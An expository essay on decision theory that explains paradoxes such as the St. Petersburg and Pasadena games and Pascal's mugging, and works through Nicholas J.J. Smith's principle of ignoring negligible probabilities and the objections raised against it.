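# Rationally negligible probabilities: Nicholas J.J. Smith's case for ignoring tiny chances

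## Why do tiny probabilities cause trouble for decision theory?

Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent should choose when she does not know what the outcome will be. Under its standard rule, she weighs every possible outcome by its probability, even outcomes that are almost certain not to happen. Nicholas J.J. Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, argued in two papers in the journal *Mind* (2014 and 2016) that a rational agent may ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes. His case starts from gambles to which the standard rule assigns an infinite value or cannot assign any value, the oldest of which dates from 1713.

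### Expected utility

The standard rule is to maximize expected utility, where utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, use the example of a bet on a fair coin. Heads pays you $10, tails costs you $1, and you value every dollar equally. The expected utility of the bet is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5. Refusing has an expected utility of 0, so you should take the bet. Philosophers use "lottery" or "gamble" for an option whose possible outcomes each have a probability.

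Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, sets out two arguments for maximizing expected utility. The first is that over many repetitions, the average gain per bet will very probably be close to the bet's expected utility. The second relies on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose preferences obey four axioms chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility. The axioms seem sensible. One of them, continuity, requires that if you prefer a great prize to a modest one, and the modest one to nothing, then you also prefer the modest prize for sure to a small enough chance of the great prize with nothing otherwise.

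The long-run argument is weakest when probabilities are tiny. If a win is so unlikely that the agent will almost certainly never get one, however often she plays, then always taking the bet will almost certainly leave her worse off. Kosonen points out that in such cases the argument would count against maximizing expected utility.

### The St. Petersburg game

The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described the first such gamble, which used a die, in a letter to Pierre Rémond de Montmort dated 9 September 1713 (translated by Richard Pulskamp in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, 2013). In 1728 Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin, and the game has kept that form. The player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, she wins 2^n: 2 on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third. In the modern version these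 are units of utility, not money.

The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2^n, so the expected utility is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Every term is 1 and there are infinitely many terms, so the sum is infinite. Under the standard rule, the player should therefore pay any finite price for a single game, even though she has a 3/4 chance of winning no more than 4. The chance that the game lasts more than twenty tosses is less than one in a million, but those longer games contribute all but 20 units of the infinite sum.

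The player always wins a finite amount, so the gamble comes out as worth more than anything it can pay. The decision theorist James Joyce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, calls this absurd for bettors who value a wager only as a means to a larger fortune.

Doubting that anyone could pay what the bet promises does not remove the problem. Richard Jeffrey, another decision theorist, said that anyone who offers the game is a liar, since he pretends to have a bank without limit. But as Hájek and Smithson observed, if you give any positive probability to the offer being sound, the expected payoff is still infinite, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is infinity. To avoid this result, you would have to be completely certain that the offer is a fraud.

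### The Pasadena and Altadena games

The standard rule gives a verdict on the St. Petersburg game, though a bad one. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, devised the Pasadena game, for which the rule gives no verdict. The player again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, she wins 2^n/n when n is odd and loses 2^n/n when n is even. A companion, the Altadena game, pays exactly 1 more than the Pasadena game however the coin lands.

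| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| St. Petersburg | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Pasadena | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 |
| Altadena | 3 | −1 | 11/3 | −3 | 37/5 |

Multiply each Pasadena payoff by its probability and the powers of 2 cancel, which leaves

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

Added in this order, the terms approach the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. That looks like a perfectly good price for the game. The trouble is that the total depends on the order. Take one positive term and then two negative ones, over and over:

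1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − …

Each positive term combines with the negative term after it, so 1 − 1/2 becomes 1/2, and 1/3 − 1/6 becomes 1/6. The series becomes 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is the original series with every term halved. The same numbers now add up to about 0.35.

Bernhard Riemann proved in the nineteenth century that a series of this kind can reach any total if its terms are reordered. To reach 345, for example, one can add positive terms until the running total passes 345, then negative terms until it drops below, then positive terms again, and so on. The positive terms add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity, so there are always enough terms left to cross 345 again. Each crossing overshoots by no more than the size of the last term added, and because the terms shrink towards zero, the total converges to 345. Other orderings send the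 total to infinity or minus infinity.

Nover and Hájek argue against insisting that the terms be added in the order of the tosses. In their example, someone writes each possible result and its payoff on a card, drops the pile, and picks the cards up in a new order. The same cards still specify the game completely, so nothing about the game seems to privilege one order of addition. They conclude that the Pasadena game has no expected utility, and that decision theory gives an agent no advice just where the agent needs it.

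The Altadena game makes expected utility theory's lack of an answer harder to excuse. However the coin lands, Altadena pays 1 unit more than Pasadena. It is therefore the better choice by dominance, the principle that an option which is better in every possible state should be preferred. Expected utility cannot settle the choice, because neither game has an expected utility. Terrence Fine showed that the standard axioms allow an agent to assign any finite values to the two games, including a higher value to Pasadena. Hájek and Nover, in *Complex Expectations*, take his result as a reason to reject the standard theory and look for new axioms. They seem right that a theory is missing something if it allows an agent to prefer a game that always pays less.

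### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Half a century before Bernoulli's letter, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal had argued that one should wager on God, because the reward if God exists is infinite and the stake is only finite. In modern terms, let p be your probability that God exists. The expected utility of wagering for God is p times infinity, plus some finite amount for the case in which God does not exist. This total is infinite as long as p is above zero, even if p is one in a trillion, while the expected utility of not wagering is finite.

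This insensitivity to p is the wager's strength, but Hájek and Jackson explain why it may also defeat the argument. Suppose you agree to wager for God only if ticket number 1 wins a lottery with a million tickets. One millionth of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as wagering outright. Banning infinite utilities would not be enough to block Pascal's argument, because a similar one works with finite utilities. Among the finitely many people Pascal might hope to persuade, someone assigns the smallest positive probability to God's existence, and a large enough finite reward would make wagering worthwhile even for that person.

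Pascal's mugging illustrates this finite version. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. Yudkowsky wrote the number in the computer scientist Donald Knuth's arrow notation. Two arrows between two threes give about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. The mugger's number has four arrows. You surely think the threat is absurdly unlikely, but your probability would have to be inconceivably small to offset a number that large. Under Solomonoff induction, a well-known formal version of Occam's razor, it will not be small enough, because a hypothesis loses probability as the shortest program that describes it grows longer, and a very short program can describe a very large number.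 The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that calculated strictly in this way, because tiny differences between tiny probabilities would determine its choices. He asked whether he himself ignored sufficiently small probabilities, and left the problem open.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) recast the case as a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims magical powers, and Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise he makes. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is then 100 happy days for a wallet worth one, so he hands it over.

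The same arithmetic works for any probability above zero. If you give probability p to the mugger's delivering whatever finite amount he names, and meeting his demand would lose you c in utility, he only needs to name a reward larger than c/p. He can always do this if utility has no upper limit.

The weak point is the assumption that p stays fixed as the promised reward grows. In the dialogue, Pascal at first resists because he thinks a tenfold repayment is much more likely than a two-thousandfold one. The mugger overcomes this objection by asking for a single probability that covers every promise, however extravagant. Peter Baumann objected that one's confidence should keep falling as the promise grows, and faster than the reward rises, in which case the mugging fails. The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason why it might. Where vast numbers of people exist, very few can be in a position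 to decide the fate of all the rest, so the probability that someone holds that position should be reduced in proportion to the number of people. Kosonen answers that this reason doesn't apply when the mugger offers to lengthen your own life, because it isn't surprising that you have special control over your own future. Baumann's reply could still be right, but it requires the decline to continue for promises of every size, and someone who is unsure that it does has already granted the mugger some fixed probability to work with.

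### Capping utility

Cramer proposed the first of two old remedies in his letter of 1728. He wrote that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while sensible people value it by the use they can make of it. Suppose that coins beyond the first 2^24, nearly 17 million, would give you no further pleasure. In Cramer's version of the game the prizes are 1, 2, 4 coins and so on, so each of the first 24 outcomes adds half a coin to the game's expected value and all the later ones together add one, for a total of 13 coins. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, published a similar idea in 1738, in which utility grows as the logarithm of wealth.

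Diminishing returns from money do not resolve the St. Petersburg paradox on their own. Karl Menger noticed in 1934 that the paradox returns if the prizes grow fast enough to offset the player's declining interest in money. If her utility is the logarithm of her winnings, for example, the prizes can be sums whose logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and so on. To rule out all such changes to the prizes, utility must have upper and lower bounds. The St. Petersburg game then has a finite value, the Pasadena payoffs cannot keep growing, and the mugger eventually cannot promise anything better.

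Bounded utility is well supported, since it follows from the usual axioms, including continuity. If utility were unbounded, one could construct a St. Petersburg gamble better than any sure prize. Even the slightest chance of playing it would then be better than a modest prize for certain, and continuity rules this out.

Its main drawback appears in the story that opens *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023). You are dying, and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by another 0.1%. Every trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability below one in 10^21, and you die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show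 that there are only three ways to respond. One can accept that the final ticket is better than the first, which they call recklessness and others call fanaticism. One can deny that the last ticket must be better than the first if each is better than the one before. Or one can be timid, and hold that at some point a slight loss of probability outweighs any increase in the payoff.

Anyone who puts a ceiling on utility is committed to timidity. This may be tolerable for years of one's own life, since a person might eventually have had enough of them, but it is much harder to accept for the lives of others. Kosonen points out that once the number of lives at stake is high enough to bring utility near its ceiling, saving that number for certain ranks as better than saving any larger number with a probability just below one. She also describes a coin toss in which heads creates many happy lives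 and tails gives one person a headache. Near the ceiling, a second possible headache can outweigh a vast number of additional happy lives. The ceiling also has to be low to protect anyone from the mugger, because Bostrom's Pascal still loses his wallet if it is set at a billion billion happy days. The lower the ceiling is, the sooner these consequences arise.

### Ignoring small chances

Nicolaus Bernoulli preferred a different remedy, which was to treat very small probabilities as zero. He wrote to Montmort on 20 February 1714 that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even when they could bring a very great gain, so the fair value of a gamble is not always the average of its payoffs. He suspected that this was also true of ordinary lotteries, and that a ticket is worth less than its arithmetical share of the pot when one or two huge prizes make up most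 of it.

When Cramer's solution reached him in 1728, Bernoulli answered that it missed the real reason why nobody of good sense would pay 20 coins to play. People refuse because they regard the loss as morally certain, a phrase of the period for something so probable that one may act as if it were sure, and not because they would have no use for the hundred-millionth coin. He then tried to derive a price from this, reasoning that someone who will not pay 20 coins must be treating every prize above 20 as impossible. In Cramer's version, those prizes have a combined probability of 1/32. If she ignores every outcome with a probability of 1/32 or less, the game is worth 2 coins. If she ignores only outcomes with a probability below 1/32, as in the calculation Bernoulli sent to Daniel in 1732, it is worth 2½.

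The two prices differ because of a single outcome whose probability is exactly at the cutoff. Bernoulli admitted that he could not place this cutoff precisely. Cramer replied that he could find out how much wealth would satisfy him by consulting himself, but that he could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon set a threshold in an essay of 1777, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca translated into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. He based it on mortality tables. A man of fifty-six who believes he is healthy ignores the chance that he will die within the day, so Buffon concluded that anyone may ignore a chance that small. He called even less probable outcomes "morally impossible", and ignoring them gives the St. Petersburg game a modest price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy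 objects that Buffon moves from what people do to what a rational person ought to do, when healthy people may just be careless about death. Smith's 2014 principle is a modern descendant of Buffon's proposal, but it allows the threshold to vary between decisions, and the argument for having one no longer depends on people's habits.

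## What does Smith claim, and how does his method work?

In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, Smith (2014) calls his principle Rationally Negligible Probabilities, or RNP. According to RNP, an agent has a threshold ε, greater than zero, for each lottery she faces in any decision. To decide in a fully rational way, she "need not consider outcomes of that lottery of probability less than ε".

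The order of the words in RNP matters. Every lottery has a threshold, but different lotteries can have different thresholds, just as everyone has a mother without all having the same one.

RNP allows the threshold to vary between lotteries. A single threshold for all of them would be easy to refute. Suppose it were 1 in 500,000, and a lottery had a million equally likely outcomes, half of them different kinds of disaster. Each disaster has a probability of one in a million, so the agent could ignore them all, even though there is a 50% chance that one will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this worry about ignoring half a million one-in-a-million events, and replies that the threshold can vary. For this lottery, the agent can set it below one in a million and ignore nothing.

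This reply shows that RNP does not force the agent into the mistake. But it gives her no way to tell whether a threshold is suitable. She might also face the same half a million risks in separate decisions, and if her threshold were above one in a million in each, she would ignore every risk.

### The argument from tolerance

Smith's argument for RNP is that no norm can require infinite precision. A carpenter who has to cut a board one metre long has done the job if the board is a tenth of a millimetre over. Smith holds that in any given context there must be some margin of error within which a person still meets the norm. Decision theory has a norm of ignoring outcomes whose probability is zero, and because this norm involves a specific number, it must have a margin too. Probabilities can't be negative, so the margin runs from zero up to some ε. An agent who ignores outcomes with probabilities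 in that range therefore meets the norm.

In *Unexpected Expectations*, a seminar at Smith's university, Hájek (2013) objected to both Smith's arguments and his proposal. He published his criticism in *Mind* the following year, alongside Smith's paper. Much of the dispute is about idealization and whether practical norms come with a tolerance.

Carpenters need a margin for error because saws and rulers are imperfect. But Smith asks about an ideally rational agent, who has no such limits. She knows the exact probability of every outcome in the St. Petersburg game and can add up the series in one line of algebra. It is hard to see why a norm for her should allow for human limits.

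The carpenter's margin is also harmless, because a tiny error in the board makes a tiny difference to the table. Probabilities usually work the same way. If an agent ignores a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize, her estimate of the bet's expected utility is off by only a billionth of the prize's utility. In the St. Petersburg game, though, the outcomes with probabilities below any given threshold together contribute an infinite amount. Smith holds that infinite precision never matters in an actual decision. Defenders of the standard theory can answer that it matters in this one, and an appeal to tolerance doesn't show that they are wrong. Smith can fairly respond that the error is infinite only when measured by expected utility, and that these games are the reason for doubting that measure. The Pasadena game has no expected utility, so the error can't be measured that way there.

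A further problem is that the reason for ignoring outcomes of probability zero doesn't apply to outcomes that are merely improbable. Ignoring an outcome of probability zero doesn't change the expected utility, since zero times any finite utility is zero. Ignoring an outcome with a probability of one in a million leaves out a millionth of its utility. An agent who ignores the second outcome seems to have broken the norm of weighting each outcome by its probability, rather than followed the norm about zero slightly inexactly. To avoid this objection, Smith has to treat the two norms as one with a boundary at zero, and then argue that the boundary can extend slightly above zero.

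Even the norm about zero can conflict with dominance. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a radium atom, which could decay at exactly noon even though the probability of this is zero. Suppose two prospects are identical, except that one pays more if the atom decays at noon. An agent who ignores outcomes of probability zero will be indifferent between them, even though one is better in a possible state and worse in none. One can add a rule that dominance breaks such ties, but Kosonen shows that the amended theory violates the continuity axiom.

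The tolerance argument therefore seems stronger for people who have to estimate probabilities in a hurry than for the ideal agent of decision theory. But RNP also offers a way out of a dilemma that Hájek described in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He calls it practically irrational to assign any positive probability to a genuine St. Petersburg game, because even a slight chance of one has infinite expected utility. Yet he calls it theoretically irrational to assign the game zero probability, because the evidence does not rule it out so firmly. Under RNP, you can assign the game a tiny probability and still leave it out of your decisions.

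### Truncation

Smith develops RNP into a decision method called Truncation. The agent sets a threshold for the lottery and drops every outcome whose probability is below it. She then raises the probabilities of the remaining outcomes so that they again sum to one, and calculates the expected utility as usual.

Ignoring improbable outcomes leaves probabilities that sum to less than one, so without some adjustment even a guaranteed payment would lose value. Smith gives a systematic rule for raising the remaining probabilities. The simplest such rule multiplies them all by the same factor. Kosonen calls the view that uses it Naive Discounting, and describes it as conditionalizing on the improbable outcomes not occurring, which means the agent calculates as if she had learned that none of them will happen.

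Suppose the threshold is 1/1000. The chance that the first heads comes on the ninth toss is 1/512, and on the tenth it is 1/1024, so the agent keeps the first nine outcomes and drops the rest. The nine probabilities sum to 511/512, so she multiplies each of them by 512/511, or about 1.002.

In the St. Petersburg game, each of the nine outcomes used to contribute 1 to the expected utility. The game is now worth

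9 × 512/511 ≈ 9.02

The Pasadena game is worth

(1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + 1/7 − 1/8 + 1/9) × 512/511 ≈ 0.747

The Altadena game pays 1 more than the Pasadena game in each of the nine outcomes, and their probabilities sum to one, so its value is exactly 1 higher, at about 1.747. The agent now has a reason to prefer Altadena, which she did not have under expected utility theory.

The order of addition no longer matters. Before the adjustment, the positive terms in the Pasadena sum add up to about 1.79 and the negative terms to about −1.04, so the total is about 0.75 in any order. Riemann's reordering needs infinitely many positive terms, and here there are only five. If someone drops Nover and Hájek's cards and shuffles them, the agent still keeps the same nine, because the outcome on each card is as probable as before.

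This works for any positive threshold. Since probabilities cannot sum to more than one, a lottery can have at most 1,000 outcomes with a probability of 1/1000 or more, and in general at most 1/ε outcomes with a probability of ε or more. The agent therefore always has a finite number of terms to add up. But if one of the remaining payoffs is infinite, the total will be too. Truncation therefore helps with Pascal's wager only if the agent's probability that God exists is below her threshold, and Hájek and Jackson point out that for many people it will not be.

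The method can also drop too much. A shuffled deck of 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10^67 orders. If the agent treats each order as a separate outcome and keeps a threshold of 1/1000, she will ignore every possible outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an objection to ignoring small probabilities. Smith can reply that the threshold for this lottery should be far lower, but that reply doesn't work for the radium atom, because every exact moment of decay has probability zero and any positive threshold eliminates them all. The agent would have to group the moments into intervals before she could use the method.

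The choice of threshold affects some games much more than others. Kosonen lists several that people have proposed. Buffon's was 1 in 10,000. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician of the same period, chose 1 in 144,768, and the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion in 2019. With proportional rescaling, they give these values:

| Threshold | Outcomes kept | St. Petersburg | Pasadena | Altadena |
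|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 9.02 | 0.747 | 1.747 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 13.00 | 0.730 | 1.730 |
| 1 in 144,768 | 17 | 17.00 | 0.722 | 1.722 |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | 50 | 50.00 | 0.683 | 1.683 |

As the threshold shrinks, the value of the Pasadena game approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Kenny Easwaran had already arrived at this number by showing that if a player commits in advance to enough rounds, her average payoff per round will almost certainly be close to it. The value of the St. Petersburg game instead keeps growing, by about 1 each time the agent halves her threshold.

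Lara Buchak's theory gives small probabilities less weight without ignoring any of them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it needs RNP's cutoff as well. In one example, Buchak squares the probabilities, so that a 1/8 chance of a prize counts as 1/64. That makes the value of the original St. Petersburg game finite, but larger prizes make it infinite again. If the player wins 4^n when the first heads comes on toss n, the squared probability is 1/4^n, so every term in the sum is 1.

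Hájek prefers to accept the infinite value. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued from versions of the St. Petersburg game that end early. A version that is called off if no heads has come by the tenth toss is worth 10, one that is called off after the eleventh is worth 11, and so on. The full game never pays less than any of these versions and sometimes pays more, so it must be worth more than every whole number. An agent who uses Truncation with a threshold of 1/1000 instead values the full game and every version that runs for ten tosses or more at the same 9.02. But to resist Hájek's argument, she has to deny that a game is worth more if it sometimes pays more and never pays less.

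### Why Smith gives up some compositionality

Evaluative compositionality is the requirement that the values and probabilities of a gamble's outcomes determine the gamble's value. Hájek describes this as the orthodox view in decision theory. Truncation violates it, because two agents who agree on every payoff and probability in the St. Petersburg game can still value it differently, one at 9 and the other at 50, if their thresholds differ.

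Smith accepts this because he thinks the violation is limited. He rejects a simpler response to the Pasadena game partly because it would violate compositionality wholesale. Fine showed that the standard axioms allow an agent to assign the Pasadena game any finite value. Under Truncation, by contrast, payoffs and probabilities still determine the game's value once the agent has fixed her threshold, and changing the threshold can move that value only within limits. With proportional rescaling, the value stays between 0.62 and 2 at every threshold that leaves at least one outcome.

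That defence is reasonable for the Pasadena game but less convincing for the St. Petersburg game, whose value grows without limit as the threshold falls.

Letting the threshold vary between lotteries causes another difficulty. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game always pays 1 more than the St. Petersburg game. With a threshold of 1/1000 for both, Petrograd is worth exactly 1 more, as it should be. But if the agent uses 1/1000 for Petrograd and 1/10,000 for St. Petersburg, she values Petrograd at about 10 and St. Petersburg at about 13, so she chooses the game that always pays less. RNP alone does not rule this out, so Smith needs some condition that connects the thresholds. He does accept a condition on how an agent ignores outcomes across lotteries, called Weak Consistency, which the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs has used to object to RNP. Smith's second paper, from 2016, is part of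 that exchange.

### Permission and finite lotteries

RNP permits an agent to ignore improbable outcomes but doesn't require her to, so she can accept it and still count every outcome of the St. Petersburg game and pay a fortune to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Smith would need a stronger principle to show that she is irrational, which would be harder to defend. If an agent can be perfectly precise without any disadvantage, as she can in this game, it is difficult to argue that she must not be precise.

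She could even pay the fortune while using Truncation. With a threshold of 1/2^1000, she keeps a thousand outcomes and values the game at 1,000. RNP gives her no reason to set a higher threshold.

How serious this is depends on what one finds paradoxical about the game. If the problem is that sensible people who refuse to pay 20 units are irrational under the standard theory, permission is enough, because RNP makes their refusal rational. But if the problem is that the theory makes it rational to pay a million, RNP does not solve it.

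The other limitation is that RNP is trivially true for lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Every such lottery has a smallest positive probability, and if the agent sets her threshold below it, she satisfies RNP without ignoring anything that could affect her decision. Even a strict follower of expected utility theory can therefore accept RNP for these lotteries.

This matters because finite lotteries can be just as troubling as infinite ones. A St. Petersburg game capped at a million tosses has an expected utility of a million, which is an absurd price for a game that will probably pay 2 or 4. In Bostrom's example, Pascal thinks the probability that the mugger will keep his promise is one in 10 quadrillion. If Pascal ignores only probabilities below one in 100 quadrillion, he satisfies RNP and still hands over his wallet.

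Smith presumably intends something stronger, since a margin that excludes nothing is hardly a margin. But the tolerance argument shows at most that some positive threshold exists, and anyone who wants to ignore the mugger has to add a premise about how high it is. Buffon tried to supply one with his mortality tables. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* addresses the complaints that any choice of threshold is arbitrary and that it makes no sense for the norms of rational behaviour to change abruptly at some probability. It starts by separating kinds of uncertainty, one of which concerns chances within a model of the world, such as the 1 in 38 chance of a particular number at roulette.

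An epistemic premise could explain why someone should disregard a tiny probability that is little more than a guess, but not why they should disregard one in the St. Petersburg game, where the player knows every probability exactly.

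## Can small probabilities be ignored without making bad choices?

An agent whose thresholds differ between lotteries can make the same mistake with the Pasadena game as with Petrograd, and choose a game that always pays less. Suppose a casino offers her the plain Pasadena game and an improved version that always pays 0.05 more. With a threshold of 1/1000 for the plain game, she keeps nine outcomes and values it at 0.747, as before. With a threshold of 1/500 for the improved game, she keeps only eight outcomes and values it at

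(1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − … − 1/8) × 256/255 + 0.05 ≈ 0.687

She chooses the plain game, which violates dominance. She makes this mistake because she leaves the ninth outcome out of the improved game but counts it in the plain one, where its gain of about 57 units adds 0.11 to the game's value.

The agent could adopt a rule against choosing dominated options, but the rule would be too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Petrogradskij game, which pays 1 more than the St. Petersburg game on every toss except the hundredth, where it pays 1 less. Petrogradskij is almost certain to pay more than the St. Petersburg game but does not dominate it. If the casino makes a similar change to the improved Pasadena game, the rule no longer applies and the agent is back to comparing 0.687 with 0.747.

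Making her ignore the same outcomes in both games works better. If she keeps nine outcomes of each game, the improved game is worth 0.797 and she chooses correctly, with or without the change to the hundredth toss. To prevent the mistake, Weak Consistency must at least require an agent who ignores a result of the coin in one lottery to ignore it in the lotteries she compares with that one.

Matching the ignored outcomes does not remove every conflict with dominance. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson give an example in which one action yields 1 in all three states, while another yields 1 in two of them and −1 in the third. An agent who ignores the third state will see no difference between the two actions. Martin Smith replies that expected utility can break such ties (*In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*). His own theory ignores states that are abnormal, in that they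 would call for special explanation, whereas other theories ignore improbable states. The tie-breaker works in this example but not in the Pasadena game, which has no expected utility.

### Isaacs's objection

Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 that the condition creates a new problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of his result, RNP and Weak Consistency together imply that an agent will sometimes take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

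One reconstruction of the argument uses the Pasadena game. Suppose the casino offers the plain game and an endless series of variants, numbered from 1. Variant k pays 0.01 units more than the plain game if the first heads comes by toss k, and 1,000,000 × 2^k units less if it comes later. The chance that it comes later is 1/2^k, so taking any variant instead of the plain game has an expected loss of about a million units.

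1. Under RNP, the agent has some positive threshold for the plain game. If it is 1/1000, she ignores every toss after the ninth.
2. Under Weak Consistency, she ignores the same tosses in every variant.
3. Variant 9 pays 0.01 more than the plain game on each of the first nine tosses, and all its extra losses come on tosses that she ignores. She therefore values it at exactly 0.01 more.
4. So she prefers variant 9 to the plain game, although there is a 1 in 512 chance that it will cost her 512 million units.

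A lower threshold does not help. If she counts the first fifty tosses, variant 50 looks better than the plain game, and its expected loss is just as large. The casino can also make the reward smaller than 0.01 and the losses as large as it likes. She could reject the variants by using a much lower threshold for them than for the plain game, but she would give up Weak Consistency and could again choose a game that always pays less.

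Smith replied later that year in *Infinite Decisions and Rationally Negligible Probabilities*. He first asks whether his view has this implication, which depends on whether infinite decisions are legitimate. He then concludes that the implication is not a bad one.

The casino example shows why infinite decisions matter. If the series stopped at variant 100, the agent could set her threshold low enough to count the first two hundred tosses, which would account for almost all of the expected loss from every variant. She can do the same for any finite list, but an endless list contains, for any threshold she chooses, a variant that would lead her to make a bad choice.

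We have some reason to distrust choices from endless lists. If a genie offers to pay you any whole number of units you name, you could always have named a larger number, so no theory of choice can identify a best answer. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, present six puzzles about decisions that involve infinities and note that none has a universally accepted solution. A theory that goes wrong only in such decisions may be no worse than its rivals.

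But it is awkward for Smith to rely on this, because he designed Truncation for games with infinitely many outcomes, which no real casino could run. If those games are a fair test of decision theory, it is hard to see why a game with infinitely many variants is not, especially since a player could choose a variant just by naming a number.

A defender of RNP can reply that this implication is not bad, because the risk looks enormous only to someone who multiplies the ignored losses by their probabilities, which RNP does not require. If an agent may ignore the remote prizes in the St. Petersburg game, she may ignore remote losses too. This reply is consistent, but ignoring losses is less attractive than ignoring prizes. Someone who refuses to pay for a remote prize keeps what she has, whereas the agent in the casino risks ruin for a hundredth of a unit. The ignored outcomes also have a total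 probability of 1/512, which is above the 1/1000 threshold, although each one falls below it.

Isaacs's result shows that Smith cannot accept RNP, Weak Consistency and infinite decisions and still condemn gambles like variant 9. This doesn't refute RNP by itself, because Smith can reject infinite decisions or tolerate the gambles. Rejecting infinite decisions has fewer practical drawbacks, but it weakens his claim to have a theory for ideal cases, since the Pasadena game is one of them.

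### The description problem

The shuffled-deck problem can affect ordinary prizes too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that the devil offers you ten years of happy life with probability 1/2. The offer is valuable if you treat "ten happy years" as one outcome, but if you treat each slightly different way the years could go as a separate outcome, each is improbable enough to ignore and the offer is worth nothing.

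Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, gives a case in which appealing to a right level of description does not help. Two military commanders, Boris and Doris, have an absolute duty not to kill civilians, and both ignore probabilities below 0.003. They want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.004 chance of malfunctioning. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. If Doris's malfunctions, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 people inside or one with 101. Boris has to count his 0.004 chance of killing civilians, so he is not permitted to fire. Doris has two chances of 0.002 and ignores both, so she is permitted to fire. Both descriptions are correct, because the possible outcomes really are different, but the difference is far too slight to justify opposite answers.

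This is a decisive objection to a fixed threshold. Smith can say that Doris should use a lower threshold, but he needs a reason for lowering it other than that the missile might kill a hundred people. Barrington considers thresholds that depend on how finely one divides the possibilities, and argues that they still have the problem.

Ignoring a possibility can also distort other choices that depend on it. Barrington points out that an agent who treats a state as having no probability will not take any bet on it. Suppose a homeowner ignores the chance of a fire when she decides whether to leave a candle burning. If she ignores it in all her decisions, she will also refuse to pay a penny for fire insurance. RNP lets her use a lower threshold when she thinks about insurance. But if she must decide about the candle and the insurance together, Weak Consistency, the condition that protects her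 from dominated choices, seems to require her to count the fire for both or for neither.

### Tail discounting

Beckstead and Thomas fix the description problem with tail discounting, which ignores the extremes of a prospect instead of its improbable outcomes. A payoff is in the right tail if the probability of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and in the left tail if the probability of doing at least that badly is below the threshold. An agent compares prospects by their expected value given that the payoff is in neither tail, and uses the tails only to break ties.

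Suppose the devil will give you between zero and one year of happy life, chosen at random, and your threshold is 1/100. As with the radium atom, Truncation would drop every possible result. Tail discounting leaves out only the shortest and longest hundredths of the range, so the prospect is worth half a year, as it should be. Doris also gets the same answer as Boris under tail discounting, because her chance of killing at least 99 people is 0.004. With a threshold of 1/1000, the St. Petersburg game is worth about 10, close to its value under Truncation.

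A difficulty remains at the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas compare two prospects whose probabilities differ by a few trillionths of a percent. One would create 10^80 lives, with a probability just below the threshold, and the other would create a single life, with a probability just above it. Under tail discounting, the first prospect is no better than the second. Near the threshold, a tiny difference in probability outweighs any difference in what is at stake.

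The threshold also allows some bets that people find objectionable. If it is 0.00001 and utility has no upper limit, an agent will give up any sure payoff for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one. It is hard to believe that this bet is reasonable while the same bet at 0.00001 is foolish. Beckstead and Thomas mention that a vague threshold might soften the problem, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable.

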